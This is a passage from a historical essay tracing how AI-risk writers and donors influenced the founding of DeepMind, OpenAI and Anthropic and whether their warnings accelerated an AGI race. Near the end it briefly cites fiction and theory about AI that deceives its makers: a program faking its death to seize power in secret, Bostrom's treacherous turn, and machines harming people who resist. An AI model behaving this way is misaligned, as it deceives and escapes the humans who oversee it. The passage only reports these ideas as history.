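The best-documented influence came through a few introductions and investments. In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman were looking for money to build AGI, when few investors cared about AI. Legg already knew Yudkowsky's ideas and had argued with him on Overcoming Bias. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who was already a donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel and his firm put £1.4 million into the new company, DeepMind, as its first major investors. Jaan Tallinn invested later, as he clarified in a comment on the post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, where he put his fund's eventual stake at about 1%.

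Fear of AI then helped sell DeepMind. Elon Musk told Hassabis that he wanted to settle Mars in case of disaster on Earth, and Hassabis answered that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk had not thought of this, and soon invested. When Google bought DeepMind for $650 million, the founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook had offered the founders more money but refused these conditions.

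Similar fears and some wounded pride led to the founding of OpenAI in 2015. Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, and Sam Altman, the other main founder, praised it on his blog in early 2015. In July 2015 Musk quarrelled with Google's Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital minds. Musk met Altman and several researchers a few weeks later, and they founded OpenAI by the end of the year. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed more than 80 people, also stress Musk's anger at losing DeepMind to Google. Bostrom's book gave the founders a reason to want a careful laboratory but does not explain why they wanted to own one. In a profile of Yudkowsky, DT Next quotes Altman as saying he was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI".

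Anthropic's ties to effective altruism were closer. Amodei, Karnofsky's former housemate and adviser, had led OpenAI's work on large language models. He disliked the company's commercial turn after Microsoft invested in 2019, so he and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman. When this failed, about 15 people left to found Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first round of investment. Anthropic soon depended on Amazon and Google, two of the largest businesses in the world, which invested $4 billion and $2 billion.

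### Whether the warnings started a race

Metz and colleagues find it paradoxical that many of the people who fear AI most are also working hardest to build it. Altman was blunter, writing in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. Altman had a motive to tease a critic, but the sequence of events supports his claim. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find money. DeepMind's success alarmed Musk, which led him to help create OpenAI, and OpenAI's chatbot pushed Google into releasing its own. Hanson had warned in 2008 that writers who describe a technology as a contest for total power can bring about such a contest.

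The companies' founders answer that they never intended to stop the technology. Suleyman saw no contradiction, because he expected AI to bring huge benefits and the aim was "to mitigate the downsides". This reply is consistent with Yudkowsky's plans when he founded his institute in 2000, but hard to reconcile with his later views. He has condemned OpenAI's launch as a disaster for humanity's chances of survival.

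Others argue that the race would have happened anyway. In 2012 Hinton and two graduate students showed how well a neural network could recognise objects in pictures. The Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million, and Hinton responded by holding an auction, which Google won with a bid of $44 million against Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind. The bidders did not need a theory of superintelligence to see that the work was valuable. But commercial demand for image-recognition software is different from a race to build AGI. DeepMind and OpenAI pursued AGI years before most large companies took it seriously, so the warnings probably brought the race forward, though nobody can say by how much.

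Some people concerned about safety joined the companies because they thought it better to have careful people in the lead than careless ones. This approach has had mixed results. OpenAI's board, which included Helen Toner, formerly of Open Philanthropy, fired Altman in November 2023 because its members no longer trusted him, but investors and employees forced them to take him back within five days. However, the leading companies now employ many safety researchers and publish some unflattering results about their own models, which they might never have looked for without those researchers.

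### Who else would have raised the alarm

Without Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom, the arguments would probably still exist, since earlier writers had published versions of them before Yudkowsky was born. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that "the dominance of the machine" came nearer as machines improved. Much of the rest came from science fiction. Muehlhauser's timeline includes a 1947 story by Jack Williamson in which machines ordered to guard people from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists, which is what Bostrom later called perverse instantiation. In 1966 a writer named Cade predicted that nations would race to hand their decisions to intelligent machines and that a single world dictatorship would result. In Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program fakes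 its own death to gain power in secret, much like Bostrom's treacherous turn.

Almost nobody acted on the early warnings about AI. I. J. Good asked for an association to study the problem in 1970, but nobody founded an institute for the purpose until thirty years later. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, reached a far larger audience in April 2000 with an essay in Wired that urged people to give up dangerous research on robotics, genetics and nanotechnology. The essay caused a sensation but did not lead to a lasting field of AI safety research. A conversation with Ray Kurzweil had prompted Joy's fears, so he was not wholly independent of the transhumanists. Stuart Russell asked in his 1995 textbook what would happen if AI research succeeded, and a later edition discussed Yudkowsky's Friendly AI. Russell's concern therefore began separately from the debates and later drew on them.

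Hinton is a better test of the debates' influence because he came from outside the community that held them. Wright (2026) recalls him enthusiastically explaining neural networks in an interview that Wright published in 1984. In 2015 Hinton told Bostrom that he did not expect machines to match people before 2070. Language models later convinced him that the danger was much nearer, and he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about it. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, signed the open letter on AI safety in 2015 but made the subject his main concern only after ChatGPT appeared. Both men had encountered the arguments years earlier, but only working systems persuaded them that the problem was urgent.

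Hinton and Bengio would probably have raised the alarm in 2023 even if the mailing lists had never existed. But by then hundreds of people were working on AI safety, many of them paid by donors whom these debates had persuaded. They had a vocabulary, a list of technical problems, and colleagues inside the leading companies. Without these people, governments looking for advice might have turned first to AI ethics researchers or to engineers who certify aircraft and power stations. Those advisers would have had less work to offer on machines that deceive their makers, and perhaps a broader idea of what counts as harm.
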